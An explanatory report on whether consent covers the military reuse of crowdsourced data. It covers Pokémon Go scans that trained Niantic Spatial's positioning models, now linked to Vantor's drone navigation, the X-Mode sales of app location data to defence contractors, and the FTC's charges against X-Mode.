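# Consent and purpose limits when crowdsourced data is reused for military AI

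## Consent, purpose limits and the ways civilian data reach military AI

Players of Pokémon Go, a mobile game that places virtual creatures in real streets, can earn in-game rewards by filming places such as statues from several sides and uploading the recordings. The game's developer trained software on these recordings to recognise physical places, and that software may eventually help military drones find their position where satellite navigation fails, as Josh Taylor reported in the Guardian article *Pokémon Go data trained AI that could assist military drones* (2026). This raises the question of whether players' agreement to upload the recordings also covers military use of software trained on them.

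The same question arises for people who share their location with an app, post photographs online, label images for small fees or give blood to a biobank, which stores samples and health records for research. The legal and ethical answers can differ. European law lets organisations use personal data on several grounds besides consent, so a use that no contributor agreed to may still be lawful. A contributor may also have pressed every required button without knowing how their data would be used.

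### What makes consent valid

Informed consent is agreement given freely by someone who understands what they are agreeing to. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, defines consent in its opening chapter, *General provisions*, as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, which must be expressed through a statement or a clear affirmative act. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, explains how to apply this definition in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). Consent is invalid if any of the four elements is missing, and an organisation that relies on consent must prove that it is valid.

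Consent is free when a person can refuse or withdraw it without detriment. Where a company folds consent into terms that the user cannot negotiate, the EDPB presumes that it was not free. One of its examples is a photo-editing app that will not run unless users accept location tracking and behavioural advertising, neither of which photo editing needs. The EDPB's guidelines allow incentives if the company can show that people still had a real choice. In one example they accept, a fashion retailer's customer who withdraws consent loses personalised discounts but still gets the general ones. The statue scan looks more like the discount than the photo app. Players had to opt in to scanning, and those who never scanned anything missed a reward but could still play. Their consent was therefore probably free, even if it was invalid for other reasons.

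Specificity is harder to satisfy. A company has to decide on a purpose before it asks for consent, and it has to ask separately for each purpose. "Improving users' experience" and "future research" are usually too vague without more detail. The EDPB gives the example of a cable television network that collects viewing habits, with consent, to recommend films, and later wants to let other firms target advertisements at the same viewers. The network needs new consent, or another legal ground that fits the situation better. Reusing data from a game for a drone is a much larger change of purpose. Niantic, the developer of Pokémon Go, invited players to scan places to "create exciting new AR experiences for Trainers worldwide" (AR is augmented reality, and Trainers are the players), according to PC Gamer's *Pokémon Go data was used to help train AI systems* (2026).

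For consent to be informed, people need to know at least who is collecting the data, what kind of data it is, what it will be used for, and that they may withdraw their consent. If the company will pass the data to other organisations that want to rely on the same consent for their own purposes, it must name them. It must explain all this in language an average person can understand, and it may not hide it in general terms and conditions.

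People may still not understand what they are consenting to. Tom Sulston of Digital Rights Watch, an Australian campaign group, told Taylor that most people do not read "vast legal documents" before playing a video game. The GDPR addresses understanding indirectly, by requiring clear notices, and is stricter about children. The EDPB's summary *Consent under GDPR* (2026) explains that when an online service aimed directly at children relies on consent, a parent must give or authorise it for anyone under 16, though countries may lower that age to 13.

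The requirement that consent be unambiguous is the easiest to meet. Silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count, but a player who chooses to film a statue and presses "upload" has clearly acted deliberately. That act is evidence of agreement only to the upload and the uses the player knew about.

Finally, people must be able to withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it. Any earlier lawful use of the data remains lawful, but the company must stop using the data and, unless it has another legal ground for keeping them, delete them. This rule is workable for a recording on a server, but less so for one already used to train a model.

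### Terms of service and copyright licences

Niantic Spatial, formerly Niantic's mapping business, told journalists who asked about the scans that players had submitted them voluntarily, had opted in to the feature and were subject to the terms of service and privacy policy of the time. The company did not distinguish between these permissions, which serve different purposes.

Terms of service are a contract, and a user who clicks "accept" will often be bound by them without having read them. Consent to the use of personal data is a separate act with stricter conditions, and the EDPB holds that contract and consent "cannot be merged and blurred". A company can rely on the contract, rather than consent, for data it strictly needs to provide the service, such as a delivery address. It is hard to argue that providing Pokémon Go requires training a navigation system for a third party.

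A copyright licence is permission from a work's rights holder to copy and reuse it. PC Gamer reported that Pokémon Go's terms gave Niantic a perpetual, worldwide, "transferable, sublicenseable (through multiple tiers)" licence to players' content. The licence settles whether the company infringes the player's copyright in a recording, but it has no bearing on privacy. A passer-by who walks through the shot has no copyright in it to license and has never seen the terms.

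A player who withdraws consent does not cancel a perpetual licence. Copyright law would still allow the company to copy the recording, but data protection law could forbid it to use any personal data in it. The licence is closer in breadth to blanket consent, which allows any future use without limits or oversight, than to the broad consent that biobanks seek, which has both.

### Personal data, controllers and purpose limitation

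The GDPR protects only personal data, which it defines as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. *General provisions* lists location data and online identifiers among the things that can identify someone. Even a scan of a statue can therefore be personal data if the company stores it with an account name, a time and a place, because it then records where a player was. Faces in the background may be personal data as well. If the company removes all of this so thoroughly that nobody can be identified, the GDPR stops applying to what is left, even if it is used for military purposes.

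The definition has been up for revision under the Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed amendments to the GDPR and other EU digital laws. In October, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White, 2026) reported that the member states had agreed to keep the existing definition, but the final text still had to be negotiated.

A controller is the organisation that decides why and how personal data are used. A firm that only stores scans on Niantic's instructions is a processor, which acts on the controller's behalf. A defence contractor that bought the scans and used them for its own purposes would also be a controller. It could not rely on the players' original consent unless Niantic had named it when asking for that consent.

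Purpose limitation is the rule that personal data collected for a stated purpose may not be used for an incompatible one. Article 5 of the GDPR requires organisations to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". The rule allows some new uses, and a compatibility test in Article 6(4) helps to judge which. It also binds controllers that never asked for consent and relied on another ground, such as legitimate interests, which requires them to weigh their own interests against those of the people concerned. The EDPB says that a company must choose its ground before it collects the data, so it cannot switch to legitimate interests if the consent it obtained turns out to be defective.

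### What training does with data

A trained model is, for the most part, a very large set of numbers, its parameters, together with a procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. Suppose the task is to work out from a picture where the camera stood. Training begins with parameters that give bad answers. The software takes one frame of the statue, guesses the camera's position and measures how far the guess lies from the true position. It then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. In its simplest form the step is

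θ′ = θ − η ∇L(θ; x, y)

where θ stands for the old parameters and θ′ for the new ones, x is the frame, y is the true position, L is the error, ∇L is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. After a great many frames the parameters capture regularities, such as how edges move against one another as a camera turns, that also hold for places no player ever filmed.

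The frame affects the model only through that small correction. After training, the model runs on its parameters, so the developer can send a customer the parameter file or sell access to the model, whether it keeps the recordings or deletes them. Niantic Spatial and its partner Vantor, whose software serves military drones, could therefore tell Taylor without contradiction that scans from the game trained Niantic's models and that Vantor received none of those scans.

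The scans also help the model work with images of places other than those scanned. Brian McClendon, Niantic Spatial's chief technology officer, told Fortune (2026) that the company regards player data as "very high-quality ground training data for other lower-quality datasets". It trains the model on dense, sharp recordings of some places so that the model can later cope with poorer images of others.

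People dispute how much of the original data survives inside a model. Niantic Spatial describes its models as a product of training and not a direct copy, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Niantic says Pokémon Go data isn't training military drones* (2026). Jeroen van den Hoven, an ethicist at Delft University of Technology, is critical of the company but views the technology similarly. He says in NL Times' *Scans by Dutch Pokémon Go players* (2026) that such models draw on many datasets and no longer contain traceable original data.

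Training cannot be assumed to always erase a record. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) points to attacks that, without access to a model's parameters, can reveal whether a particular record was in its training set or recover training data from its outputs. These attacks do not establish that a statue could be recovered from a positioning model.

The word "model" is also ambiguous. It can mean a set of trained parameters, or it can mean the stored model of the world that a visual positioning system matches against a camera's view to find the camera's location. That stored model may be a three-dimensional reconstruction of real places. If the reconstruction is built directly from players' scans, anyone who opens it can still see a scanned statue. Handing over such a reconstruction is much closer to handing over the data than supplying only trained parameters is.

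### Four routes to defence users

Civilian data reach military and intelligence users in four main ways:

- A company or data broker sells the records themselves, such as the movements of phones, to a government agency or its contractor.
- People photograph places or label images for pay, and nobody tells them that the client is military.
- A developer takes photographs or maps that their makers have openly licensed for reuse, and uses them in a system for defence.
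- A company trains a model on civilian data and supplies the model, without the data, to a defence user.

Each route raises a different problem with consent. A buyer of raw records holds personal data and needs its own legal ground. In paid work, contributors are not told who the client is, and details about the task don't make up for that. With open licences, the permission comes from the photographer, who may not be the person in the picture. It can also be difficult to trace how data were later used. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) documented more than 200 datasets from research on fairness in AI and found that basic information about them was often missing or scattered. It also cites a study of three popular face and person recognition datasets that raised concerns about unclear licences and about the further datasets and models derived from the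 originals.

Rules on data transfers can fail to cover customers for a trained model, who may never hold any personal data. Khlaaf and colleagues cite a US executive order that restricts the sale of Americans' bulk sensitive data to "countries of concern", partly because such data can help to build AI. The restrictions do not extend to models trained on the same data.

Civilian data can also reach military AI through a combination of these routes. Developers of foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, train them on personal information that they scrape from the web or buy from brokers. Some developers then work with armed forces to adapt the models using military data. A photograph or location record could therefore pass through two or three organisations before any defence user was involved.

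### Training a system and analysing data for intelligence

Defence users can also use civilian data without training a model on it. Rob Nicholls of the University of Sydney reminded Taylor that data from Strava, an app on which runners and cyclists record their routes, had already revealed the location of military facilities. Drawing the routes on a map is enough to reveal them. Analysts may well run AI software on such records, but this is training only if the records change the software's parameters.

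Contributors might object to intelligence analysis and to model training for different reasons. Intelligence analysis can expose the contributors themselves, or the people and places around them, so the complaint is mainly about privacy and safety. Training combines the contributions into a tool that someone will use on other people, perhaps far away. Van den Hoven objects to this on the players' behalf, saying they have "indirectly, perhaps minimally but still effectively" contributed to military applications. A player could make this objection even if their scan contained no personal data.

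Claims about training also require more evidence than claims about intelligence use. To establish that an agency used data for intelligence, an investigator has to show that it obtained the records and searched them, and contracts or internal documents may be enough. For training, the data must have entered the training set, the resulting model must be the one that reached the defence user, and the data should have made some difference to how well it works. Usually only the developer knows whether all this happened. The Dutch newspaper Trouw, which first reported the Pokémon Go story, could not get confirmation that the scans had trained the model meant for deployment, according to NL Times. Within a week both companies had told Taylor that the scans did train Niantic's foundation models, but it remains unclear how much the scans will contribute to the finished military system.

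In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf and colleagues argue that personal data inside commercial models links ordinary online life to "automated weapons' target lists". Their most serious examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, systems used in the war in Gaza, which they say contributed to a heavy civilian death toll through error-prone use of personal information. They acknowledge that none of these is a foundation model. Their examples for foundation models are mostly proposals and sales material, such as a suggestion that AI-generated images could help Pentagon computers to "see" a battlefield, and a contractor's advertisement for software that writes targeting reports from public sources. The paper makes a serious case that personal information already feeds military targeting, but it offers much weaker evidence that the information gets there through a commercial model's training data.

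## Pokémon Go scans and the Niantic Spatial and Vantor navigation system

Niantic released Pokémon Go in 2016. In autumn 2020 it added a scanning feature called AR Mapping, according to Hackaday's *Pokemon Go Had Players Capturing More Than They Realized* (2026). The game presented scanning tasks to players as "Field Research". Niantic chose which places had a task, so it could steer players towards the places it wanted to map. Each further recording of a place improved its three-dimensional reconstruction.

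In 2021 Niantic added Powered-Up PokéStops, which let players team up to scan the same PokéStop, a real place marked on the game's map. This second step probably explains why sources disagree about when scanning began. Taylor and the drone news site DroneXL give 2021, but PC Gamer lists both steps. Niantic's privacy policy already mentioned filming public places by July 2020.

Scanning was optional, and several people who commented under the Hackaday article said they had never done it or had found it tedious. One described earning the rewards by filming a car's interior light.

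### What players agreed to

Niantic asked players separately for permission to keep the footage, and those who gave it accepted extra terms, according to DroneXL's account of Trouw's investigation. The company's privacy policy shows what it told players about the purpose. The passage on scanning is the same in the July 2020 and June 2021 versions that an anonymous user copied into *Niantic Privacy Policy changes 21/06/2021*, a page on the text-comparison site Diffchecker.

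That passage appears in a list of things Niantic would do only with the player's consent. Players could opt in to film public spaces and send the video with location data from their phones. Niantic promised not to collect sound and to anonymise the material by blurring and other means. It would then use the recordings to build a three-dimensional understanding of real places, with the goal of "offering new types of AR experiences to our users". The passage does not mention robots, other companies' products or defence. Niantic chose consent as its legal basis and tied that consent to better games, which affects whether the later use was compatible with the original purpose.

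The policy also covered a second kind of camera data, for which Niantic relied on legitimate interests. To let several players see the same virtual creature in the same spot, the phone used its camera to work out the shape of the surroundings and sent the result to Niantic's servers. PetaPixel's *Pokémon GO Players Helped Build a 30 Billion AR Image Map* (2026) makes this data hard to distinguish from the scans, because it describes the games as gathering images through players' cameras during play. Niantic Spatial's public statements concern only the opt-in scans, and it is unclear whether the other data was used in training.

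The copyright licence is harder to date. Under Niantic's earlier terms, players gave the company a perpetual, transferable and sublicensable licence to whatever they uploaded, for use in connection with "operating and providing the Services". The same wording appears in the full text in Prima Games' *Pokemon GO Update*, an undated version in Diffchecker's *Niantic to Niantic Spatial ToS changes*, and a quotation in *Wayfarer and Ingress Updates*, a discussion on Niantic's forum.

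Niantic's (2025) terms, dated 29 May 2025, go further. They include a separate licence for "AR Content", meaning scans and other recordings that players submit through augmented-reality features. This licence extends to the "services, products and technologies of Niantic's sublicensees and transferees". PC Gamer and Hackaday both relied on this newer clause to describe what players had agreed to, but it may be the wrong one for a scan from 2021, because it is unclear when Niantic added it. However, the extra terms that players accepted before scanning may have contained something similar from the start.

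The difference matters because the older licence was tied to a purpose, though a broad one. "Services" covered any Niantic product, and the listed rights included making "any new product or service" from players' content, with help from outside parties. Niantic could argue that this wording covered its own positioning service, but it would be much harder to argue that it covered a system that a different company sells to armed forces.

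It is also unclear whether the newer terms apply to older scans. Niantic could change its terms at any time, and players accepted the changes by continuing to play, but someone who stopped playing in 2022 did not accept any change made in 2025. Niantic Spatial itself has cited the terms in force when the scans were made, which suggests that the older terms apply.

Under the 2025 terms, anyone who submits a scan also guarantees that no use of it, by Niantic or by the companies that later receive it, will infringe a third party's privacy rights. A player who films a busy square cannot know whether that is true.

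Players could switch scanning off at any time. But by Hackaday's reading of the privacy policy, they could not take back recordings they had already uploaded, because Niantic no longer treated the anonymised images as personal data.

### The 2024 model and the 2025 split

On 12 November 2024 Niantic announced its Large Geospatial Model, which learns from images with known locations roughly as a language model learns from text. The company listed AR glasses, robotics, content creation and "autonomous systems" among the model's future uses, according to 404 Media's *Pokemon Go Players Have Unwittingly Trained AI to Navigate the World*. The website SpaceTime reported that Niantic had by then gathered scans of 10 million locations, had made more than a million of them available for positioning, and was still receiving new scans.

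Two days later Brian McClendon, then Niantic's senior vice-president of engineering, spoke at an event held by Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group. Nick Waters, a Bellingcat analyst and former British Army officer, told him that such models would be "unbelievably useful" to the military and asked whether governments and armed forces might buy them. McClendon replied that he "could definitely see" it, but that it was "definitely an issue" if the use was specific to the military and was "adding amplitude to war", according to 404 Media's *Pokémon Go Data ‘Adding Amplitude to War Is Obviously an Issue’*.

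McClendon did not rule out military customers. He seems to have distinguished between general products that an army buys and products that make war more intense, but he did not say which kind a navigation aid for drones would be. His answer shows that a senior executive considered military sales a realistic prospect while players were still sending in scans. A player who relied on the privacy policies of 2020 or 2021 would have had no reason to expect such sales.

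DroneXL traces Niantic to Keyhole, a mapping firm that took money in 2003 from In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture fund. In-Q-Tel said that year that Keyhole's services were supporting US troops in Iraq. John Hanke, who ran Keyhole, later founded Niantic and now heads Niantic Spatial. This history makes the later defence work less surprising, but it does not show that players foresaw it.

In March 2025 Niantic announced that it would split in two. Scopely, a games company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns through Savvy Games Group, bought the games for $3.5 billion in a deal that closed in late May. The mapping technology went to a new company, Niantic Spatial, which belongs to Niantic's original investors, with some investment from Scopely, according to PetaPixel. The scans collected before the sale also went to Niantic Spatial. DroneXL's commentary conflates the two transactions when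 it describes the players' data as sold up a chain that ends at a sovereign wealth fund and a defence contractor.

### How visual positioning works on the ground

A satellite receiver calculates its position from radio signals, which tall buildings can reflect and an enemy can jam or fake. A visual positioning system instead uses a camera and a stored model of the world with known coordinates.

Someone first has to build the stored model, and scans are useful for this. As a player walks around a statue, the same corner of the plinth appears in many frames from different directions. Software can locate that corner in three dimensions by working out where the lines of sight cross. This technique, called photogrammetry, reconstructs the place by repeating the calculation for thousands of points.

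A delivery robot or a soldier's headset can then find its position in four steps:

1. The camera takes a picture.
2. The software picks out distinctive features, such as the corners of windows or the edge of a roof.
3. It searches the stored model for the same features.
4. It calculates where the camera must have been, and which way it was facing, for those features to appear where they do in the picture.

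The last step is geometry. Suppose that a feature has the known position Xᵢ in the stored model and appears at the point uᵢ in the picture. Let R stand for the direction in which the camera faces, t for its displacement, and π for the rule by which a lens turns a three-dimensional scene into a flat image. The software then looks for the R and t that make this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ ‖uᵢ − π(R Xᵢ + t)‖²

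Each term measures the distance between where a feature appears in the picture and where it would appear if the camera were in the supposed position. The calculation has six unknowns, three for the camera's position and three for its orientation. Each matched feature supplies two equations, one for its horizontal and one for its vertical place in the picture, so at least three matches are needed. Software uses many more because some matches will be wrong. DroneXL reports that two recognisable points can be enough, which is possible if the device's motion sensors already supply its tilt.

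Finding the same features again is often harder than the geometry, because a building looks different at dusk, in snow or from across the street. A trained model can learn to recognise it anyway. In the Fortune article *Pokémon Go players built a 30-billion-photo map that’s now training robots*, Gioino (2026) reported that Niantic Spatial's Large Geospatial Model helps reconstruct places, locate machines in them and identify what they contain.

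Niantic Spatial has acknowledged that players' recordings contributed to its positioning system as well as to training its models. A spokesperson told Gioino that scans from games went into the company's "initial VPS" (visual positioning system), though no single source defines the model and customers now supply a growing share of the data. One of these customers is Coco Robotics, which has about 1,000 delivery robots. A newer version, VPS 2.0, became available worldwide in April, according to Science News Explores' *Pokémon Go players helped build new maps of cities*.

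### Vantor's Raptor and the joint system

Vantor, which was called Maxar Intelligence until October 2025, sells satellite imagery and mapping software. It is a major supplier to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces maps and analyses imagery for the US government. DroneXL reports that one follow-on award from the agency, under a programme that serves more than 400,000 government users, is worth $70 million.

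Vantor's Raptor software applies the same idea from the air. It finds a drone's position by matching the hills, roads and buildings in video from the drone's existing camera to a three-dimensional model of the Earth's surface. Vantor built the model from more than twenty years of satellite images and describes it as accurate to three metres. Raptor also uses this matching to assign coordinates to things the drone can see, a process called georegistration.

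On 16 December 2025 the companies announced that they would combine the two systems. According to Vantor's press release (2025), the combined system should let drones, vehicles, AR glasses and other equipment share one set of coordinates when satellite navigation is jammed, faked or unavailable. Niantic Spatial would locate people and machines on the ground, and Vantor would locate those in the air. For example, a drone could send the coordinates of a blocked bridge to a soldier's device, and both would place the bridge in the same spot.

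The companies gave more detail in Niantic Spatial's *Building a Shared Coordinate System for GPS-Denied Operations Across Air and Ground* (2026), an edited version of a panel discussion at a conference in London. Tory Smith, Niantic Spatial's director of product management, listed soldier-worn devices among the equipment that could use the system. Josh Sisskind, his counterpart at Vantor, mentioned handheld devices that run ATAK, a mapping app that many soldiers use. Neither described the system as a way to choose or strike targets, but a gun crew can use shared coordinates to aim, just as a medic can use them to find a casualty.

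Smith also said that Vantor's global terrain model is meant to help Niantic Spatial's system where GPS is jammed. Visual positioning has usually needed a rough starting location, normally from GPS, to narrow its search of the stored model, and jamming may leave it without one. The combined system would still fail or be unreliable in some conditions, including dense tree cover, building interiors for which it has no reference images, and featureless places such as deserts and open sea.

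The December announcement promised field tests in early 2026, but there is no confirmation that they took place. At the conference, whose proceedings Niantic Spatial published on 12 March, Smith spoke only of "early testing" that combined Niantic's system with Vantor's terrain data and Raptor. He said the combination had cut errors by up to 70 per cent, to about 1.5 metres in many scenarios. The two figures are consistent if the comparison was with ordinary GPS, which Smith said has an error of around five metres. He did not say where the tests happened, how many there were or whether anyone had jammed a signal during them. In June both companies said the partnership was still at an early stage.

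In February 2026, Vantor won a separate US Army contract worth up to $217 million for detailed terrain data to use in simulations and mission rehearsal. The Decoder's *Pokémon Go data helped train AI now linked to military drones* notes that no public evidence links that contract to the scans.

### The Trouw report and the companies' answers

Trouw published its investigation in early June 2026. It quoted Floris De Hingh, a 34-year-old who had installed Pokémon Go on the day it came out and had never imagined that his recordings might help steer military drones. "I was just playing a game," he said, in DroneXL's translation. He had even scanned the inside of his flat. Niantic Spatial later described the scans as showing public points of interest such as statues and fountains, which it had asked players to film. De Hingh's account suggests that not everyone filmed only those places.

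Trouw reported nearly 30 billion scans, and many outlets repeated the figure, but it is almost certainly the number of images. According to SpaceTime, Niantic Spatial's website refers to more than 30 billion "posed images", which are pictures stored with the camera's position and direction. Gioino reports that the Large Geospatial Model was trained on billions of such images and hundreds of millions of scans. Since a scan is a short video, a hundred or so images from each would account for the total. Some of the images may not come from Pokémon Go, because Niantic also collected visual data through other games, including Ingress, Pikmin Bloom and Monster Hunter Now.

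Both companies answered questions from several journalists that month. Niantic Spatial's fullest statements appeared in Kotaku, a video games site.

| What the company said | Said by, and to whom | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scans helped to train an "early version" of the navigation model | Niantic Spatial, to Trouw (via NL Times) | How much of that version survives in the current one |
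| Vantor will not use data from the game | Vantor, to Trouw (via DroneXL) | Whether the scans shaped the software it will use |
| The agreement does not include sharing the scans | Niantic Spatial, to Kotaku | Exactly what the agreement does include |
| Ground scans were "one component" in training its foundation models | Niantic Spatial, to Kotaku | How large a component |
| The models are "not a copy of or a means of accessing the underlying scans" | Niantic Spatial, to Kotaku | Whether the stored model of places is part of the deal |
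| Pokémon Go data no longer goes to Niantic Spatial | Niantic Spatial, to PC Gamer and Kotaku | Whether it has kept the older scans |
| Vantor is "exploring adapting" Niantic Spatial's system to work with its own | Vantor, to PC Gamer | Whether a finished product will follow |

All these statements can be true at once. Kotaku's summary, that Vantor had denied that Pokémon Go data was used to create the model, overstated Vantor's answer. According to DroneXL, which Kotaku drew on, Vantor said that it would not use the data and declined to say whether the model had already been trained on it. Both firms then confirmed the training to Taylor. DroneXL's complaint that nobody at either company would say what the model had been trained on was therefore soon out of date, at least for the foundation models.

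It is reasonably well established that players' scans helped to build Niantic's first visual positioning system and train its foundation models, and that Niantic Spatial has agreed to combine its positioning technology with that of Vantor, a defence supplier. Both companies deny that Vantor received any scans, and none of the reporting contradicts them. No source shows that an armed force has used the joint system.

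It is much less clear how much the scans matter to what Vantor might eventually sell. If Niantic Spatial built its current model by further training the early version, the scans still influence it, though perhaps less than before. If the company started again with other data, very little of that influence may remain. The phrase "early version" could fit either case.

It is also unclear whether Vantor's customers would get access to Niantic Spatial's stored model of real places, parts of which may come directly from players' recordings. The assurance that the models are not copies concerns Niantic Spatial's foundation models and does not obviously cover the stored model. In the December announcement, Niantic Spatial's part of the system was to locate people on the ground by comparing camera images with "its model". In June, though, Vantor told PC Gamer that its positioning without GPS relied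 on its own satellite-derived data.

The test results fit Vantor's account slightly better. Niantic Spatial advertises centimetre accuracy in good conditions, but accuracy in the joint tests was about 1.5 metres, which is closer to what one would expect from a map made from satellite imagery. Dense scans of PokéStops would also be of limited use to an army fighting where few people had played the game. The scans would then mainly contribute by improving the software's ability to recognise places.

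Kotaku and NL Times both report that Niantic Spatial owns the original Pokémon Go scans, and the company's claim to a database of 30 billion images suggests that it has kept at least some of its older material. PC Gamer understood the company to mean that it no longer had access to scanning data, but the statement it quoted is about new data. In it, Niantic Spatial said that Pokémon Go data "is not shared" with it now that the game belongs to Scopely, and that scanning had ended as part of the move.

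### Van den Hoven on traceability and just war

Jeroen van den Hoven, the Delft ethicist, told Trouw that development "would never have progressed so quickly" without the players' scans. He also believes that nobody can identify which parts of the system came from them. These views are compatible, since a single scan may have no measurable effect on a model even if hundreds of millions of them have a large effect. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether the scans sped up development, but Niantic Spatial could train the same model with and without them and compare how well each version determines location.

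DroneXL goes too far in inferring from van den Hoven's point about traceability that a denial by Vantor could never be disproved. The parameters of a trained model may not reveal what it was trained on, but a developer normally knows which datasets it used, and a regulator or a court could ask to see the records. Even with full access, it would be hard to pick out one player's contribution and remove it.

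Van den Hoven told Trouw that visual positioning is a good development if it helps Ukraine win a just war against an aggressor. But he worries that the system could fall into the wrong hands, and he thinks that players "have clearly been fooled" about where their data would go. His position implies that a worthy military use does not excuse misleading the people whose data made it possible.

Not everyone would accept that players were misled. Some commenters on the Hackaday article had played Ingress, Niantic's earlier game, and said they had always assumed the company was collecting map data, which they considered a fair exchange for a free game. These players knew more than the news coverage implies, but they had guessed only that Niantic made maps. Iris Muis, a data ethics specialist at Utrecht University, told Trouw that people cannot picture how someone will use their data in five years,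 when there may be an application they fundamentally object to. A clearer notice in 2020 could have told players that other companies might use the scans in their own products, but it could hardly have named Vantor, which did not yet exist under that name, or a partnership that was five years away.

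## Phone location data sold to military contractors: X-Mode

X-Mode Social, a data broker in Virginia, sold phone location records to hundreds of clients, including contractors that worked for the US military. Most of the people tracked had only let an app see their location, whereas anyone who scanned a statue for Niantic chose to film it. X-Mode's clients also received the records themselves, while Vantor says it never received a Niantic scan.

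### How a location leaves the phone

X-Mode collected most of its data through a software development kit (SDK), a bundle of ready-made code that developers add to their apps. More than 300 apps contained it, according to the FTC's *Complaint* of April 2024. (The FTC is the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator.) The data moved in five steps:

1. A developer builds the SDK into an app, and X-Mode pays according to the number of users. An app with 50,000 daily users in the United States earned $1,500 a month, or three cents a user, as Cox (2020), in *How the U.S. Military Buys Location Data from Ordinary Apps*, reported.
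2. The app asks for permission to use the phone's location, perhaps to warn of storms. The SDK is part of the app, so the same permission covers it.
3. The SDK sends X-Mode the phone's latitude and longitude with the time. A mobile advertising identifier, a code that lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps, ties these records together.
4. X-Mode combines them with records bought from other brokers. It took in more than 10 billion location points a day.
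5. Clients license the raw records and analyse them, or give their own customers access.

The identifier contains no name, but someone with the location records can use them to find the phone owner's name. A phone is usually at its owner's home overnight, and public records may show who lives there. Some brokers also sell a service that matches advertising identifiers to names and addresses.

Location can also leak without an SDK. When an app auctions advertising space, it sends details about the phone to the bidders, and some firms collect location from that traffic.

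### Muslim Pro

The app Muslim Pro needs its users' location to remind them when to pray and show them the direction of Mecca. It had been downloaded more than 98 million times, according to its website, when Joseph Cox, a reporter at the technology site Motherboard, investigated it in November 2020. Australia's competition regulator had recently published the web address to which some apps sent data for X-Mode. Motherboard monitored Muslim Pro's network traffic and saw both the Android and iPhone versions send precise locations to that address, along with the time, the phone's model and the name of its wifi network. Will Strafach, an independent iPhone researcher, saw the iPhone version do the same.

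Cox then looked for X-Mode's customers. Archived copies of its website listed Sierra Nevada Corporation, which builds combat aircraft for the US Air Force, and Systems & Technology Research, which offers data analysis to intelligence analysts. X-Mode replied that it "does not work with" either, but did not deny having done so in the past. In a September 2020 call with Senator Ron Wyden's office, X-Mode's lawyers confirmed that it was selling data from phones in the United States to US military customers through defence contractors, but refused to name the contractors or the agencies.

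This establishes that Muslim Pro supplied data to X-Mode and that X-Mode supplied data to the military. Nobody has publicly traced a particular user's record from the app to the military, and Cox knew of no specific operation in which the military had used such data. The Markup (2022) later obtained X-Mode data from a former employee, and a second former employee said it appeared authentic.

Muslim Pro's privacy policy named two other location companies but not X-Mode, and no pop-up explained the transfer. Other apps disclosed more. Bubble level, a spirit-level app, told users that it might collect their location for tailored advertising and for research about traffic and crowds. X-Mode's privacy policy and those of some apps also listed "security, anti-crime and law enforcement" among the possible uses.

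X-Mode could argue that "security" includes defence. Chris Hoofnagle of the Berkeley Center for Law & Technology told Cox that he proposed asking instead whether a reasonable user would have foreseen the use, and agreed to it if asked directly. He thought such a user would not have had military uses in mind even after reading the disclosures. Several developers had not known about the military customers either, so they could not have told their users. After Cox's report, Muslim Pro said it would stop sharing data with X-Mode.

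Cox also found that US Special Operations Command had bought access to a separate source of location data, Babel Street's Locate X. Its users can draw a shape on a map, see which phones have been inside it, and follow one of them to its other locations. Babel Street removes names, but a former employee told Cox that "we could absolutely deanonymize a person". Cox (2021) reported in *Military unit that conducts drone strikes bought location data from ordinary apps* that another buyer was a unit of the Iowa Air National Guard that carries out strikes with Reaper drones.

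### The FTC's seven counts

The FTC announced its case in January 2024. It relied on section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. It is deceptive if it misrepresents or omits a fact that matters to people's decisions. The FTC charged X-Mode and its successor, Outlogic, on seven counts:

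1. **Sensitive places.** X-Mode unfairly sold records that could reveal visits to clinics, places of worship and shelters. It had no policy for removing such places from its raw data until at least May 2023.
2. **Ignored opt-outs.** Between 2018 and 2020 it unfairly collected and sold the locations of Android users who had opted out of personalised advertising.
3. **Its own apps.** It unfairly collected location through two apps that it published, Drunk Mode and Walk Against Humanity, without informed consent.
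4. **Other companies' apps.** It unfairly used data from these apps without taking reasonable steps to check that their users had consented.
5. **Sensitive categories.** It unfairly grouped people by characteristics such as visits to medical offices. One client, a clinical research company, licensed a list of devices whose owners had visited certain specialists and a pharmacy around Columbus, Ohio.
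6. **Undisclosed national security sales.** It deceived users of its own two apps by not telling them about these sales.
7. **Misleading templates.** It supplied other developers with notices that left out the same fact, and so gave them the means to deceive their users.

X-Mode settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court ruled on them. The law-firm blog Inside Privacy noted that a settlement binds only the parties. It also noted that a federal court had dismissed the FTC's first complaint against another location broker, Kochava, for not adequately alleging a likely substantial injury.

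### Told about advertising, sold for national security

The deception charge bears most directly on whether an app user's agreement can cover military use. A notice in Drunk Mode said that X-Mode would use people's location for "ad personalization and location-based analytics", and gave examples such as market research and studies of traffic and health. X-Mode also supplied the data to government contractors for national security purposes. The FTC argued that the notice misled people because it left out a use so different from the commercial and research uses it listed. The agency did not say that the notice contained a false statement.

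To be deceptive, the omission also had to be material, meaning it could affect people's decisions. The FTC cited general evidence that consumers care who receives their data, including law enforcement. It also cited X-Mode's advice to developers to ask for permission while the user was "trying to complete a task that clearly needs location access". In the FTC's view, this showed that X-Mode knew the apparent purpose affected whether people agreed. The complaint includes no survey of how many Drunk Mode users would have refused had they known about the contractors.

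This count alleges that X-Mode failed to disclose its national security sales. The FTC did not allege that such sales are wrong in themselves, and X-Mode could have avoided the count with a clear sentence in the notice. European law would require more, because its purpose limitation rule also restricts new uses of data that people have already handed over.

### Why contracts did not prove consent

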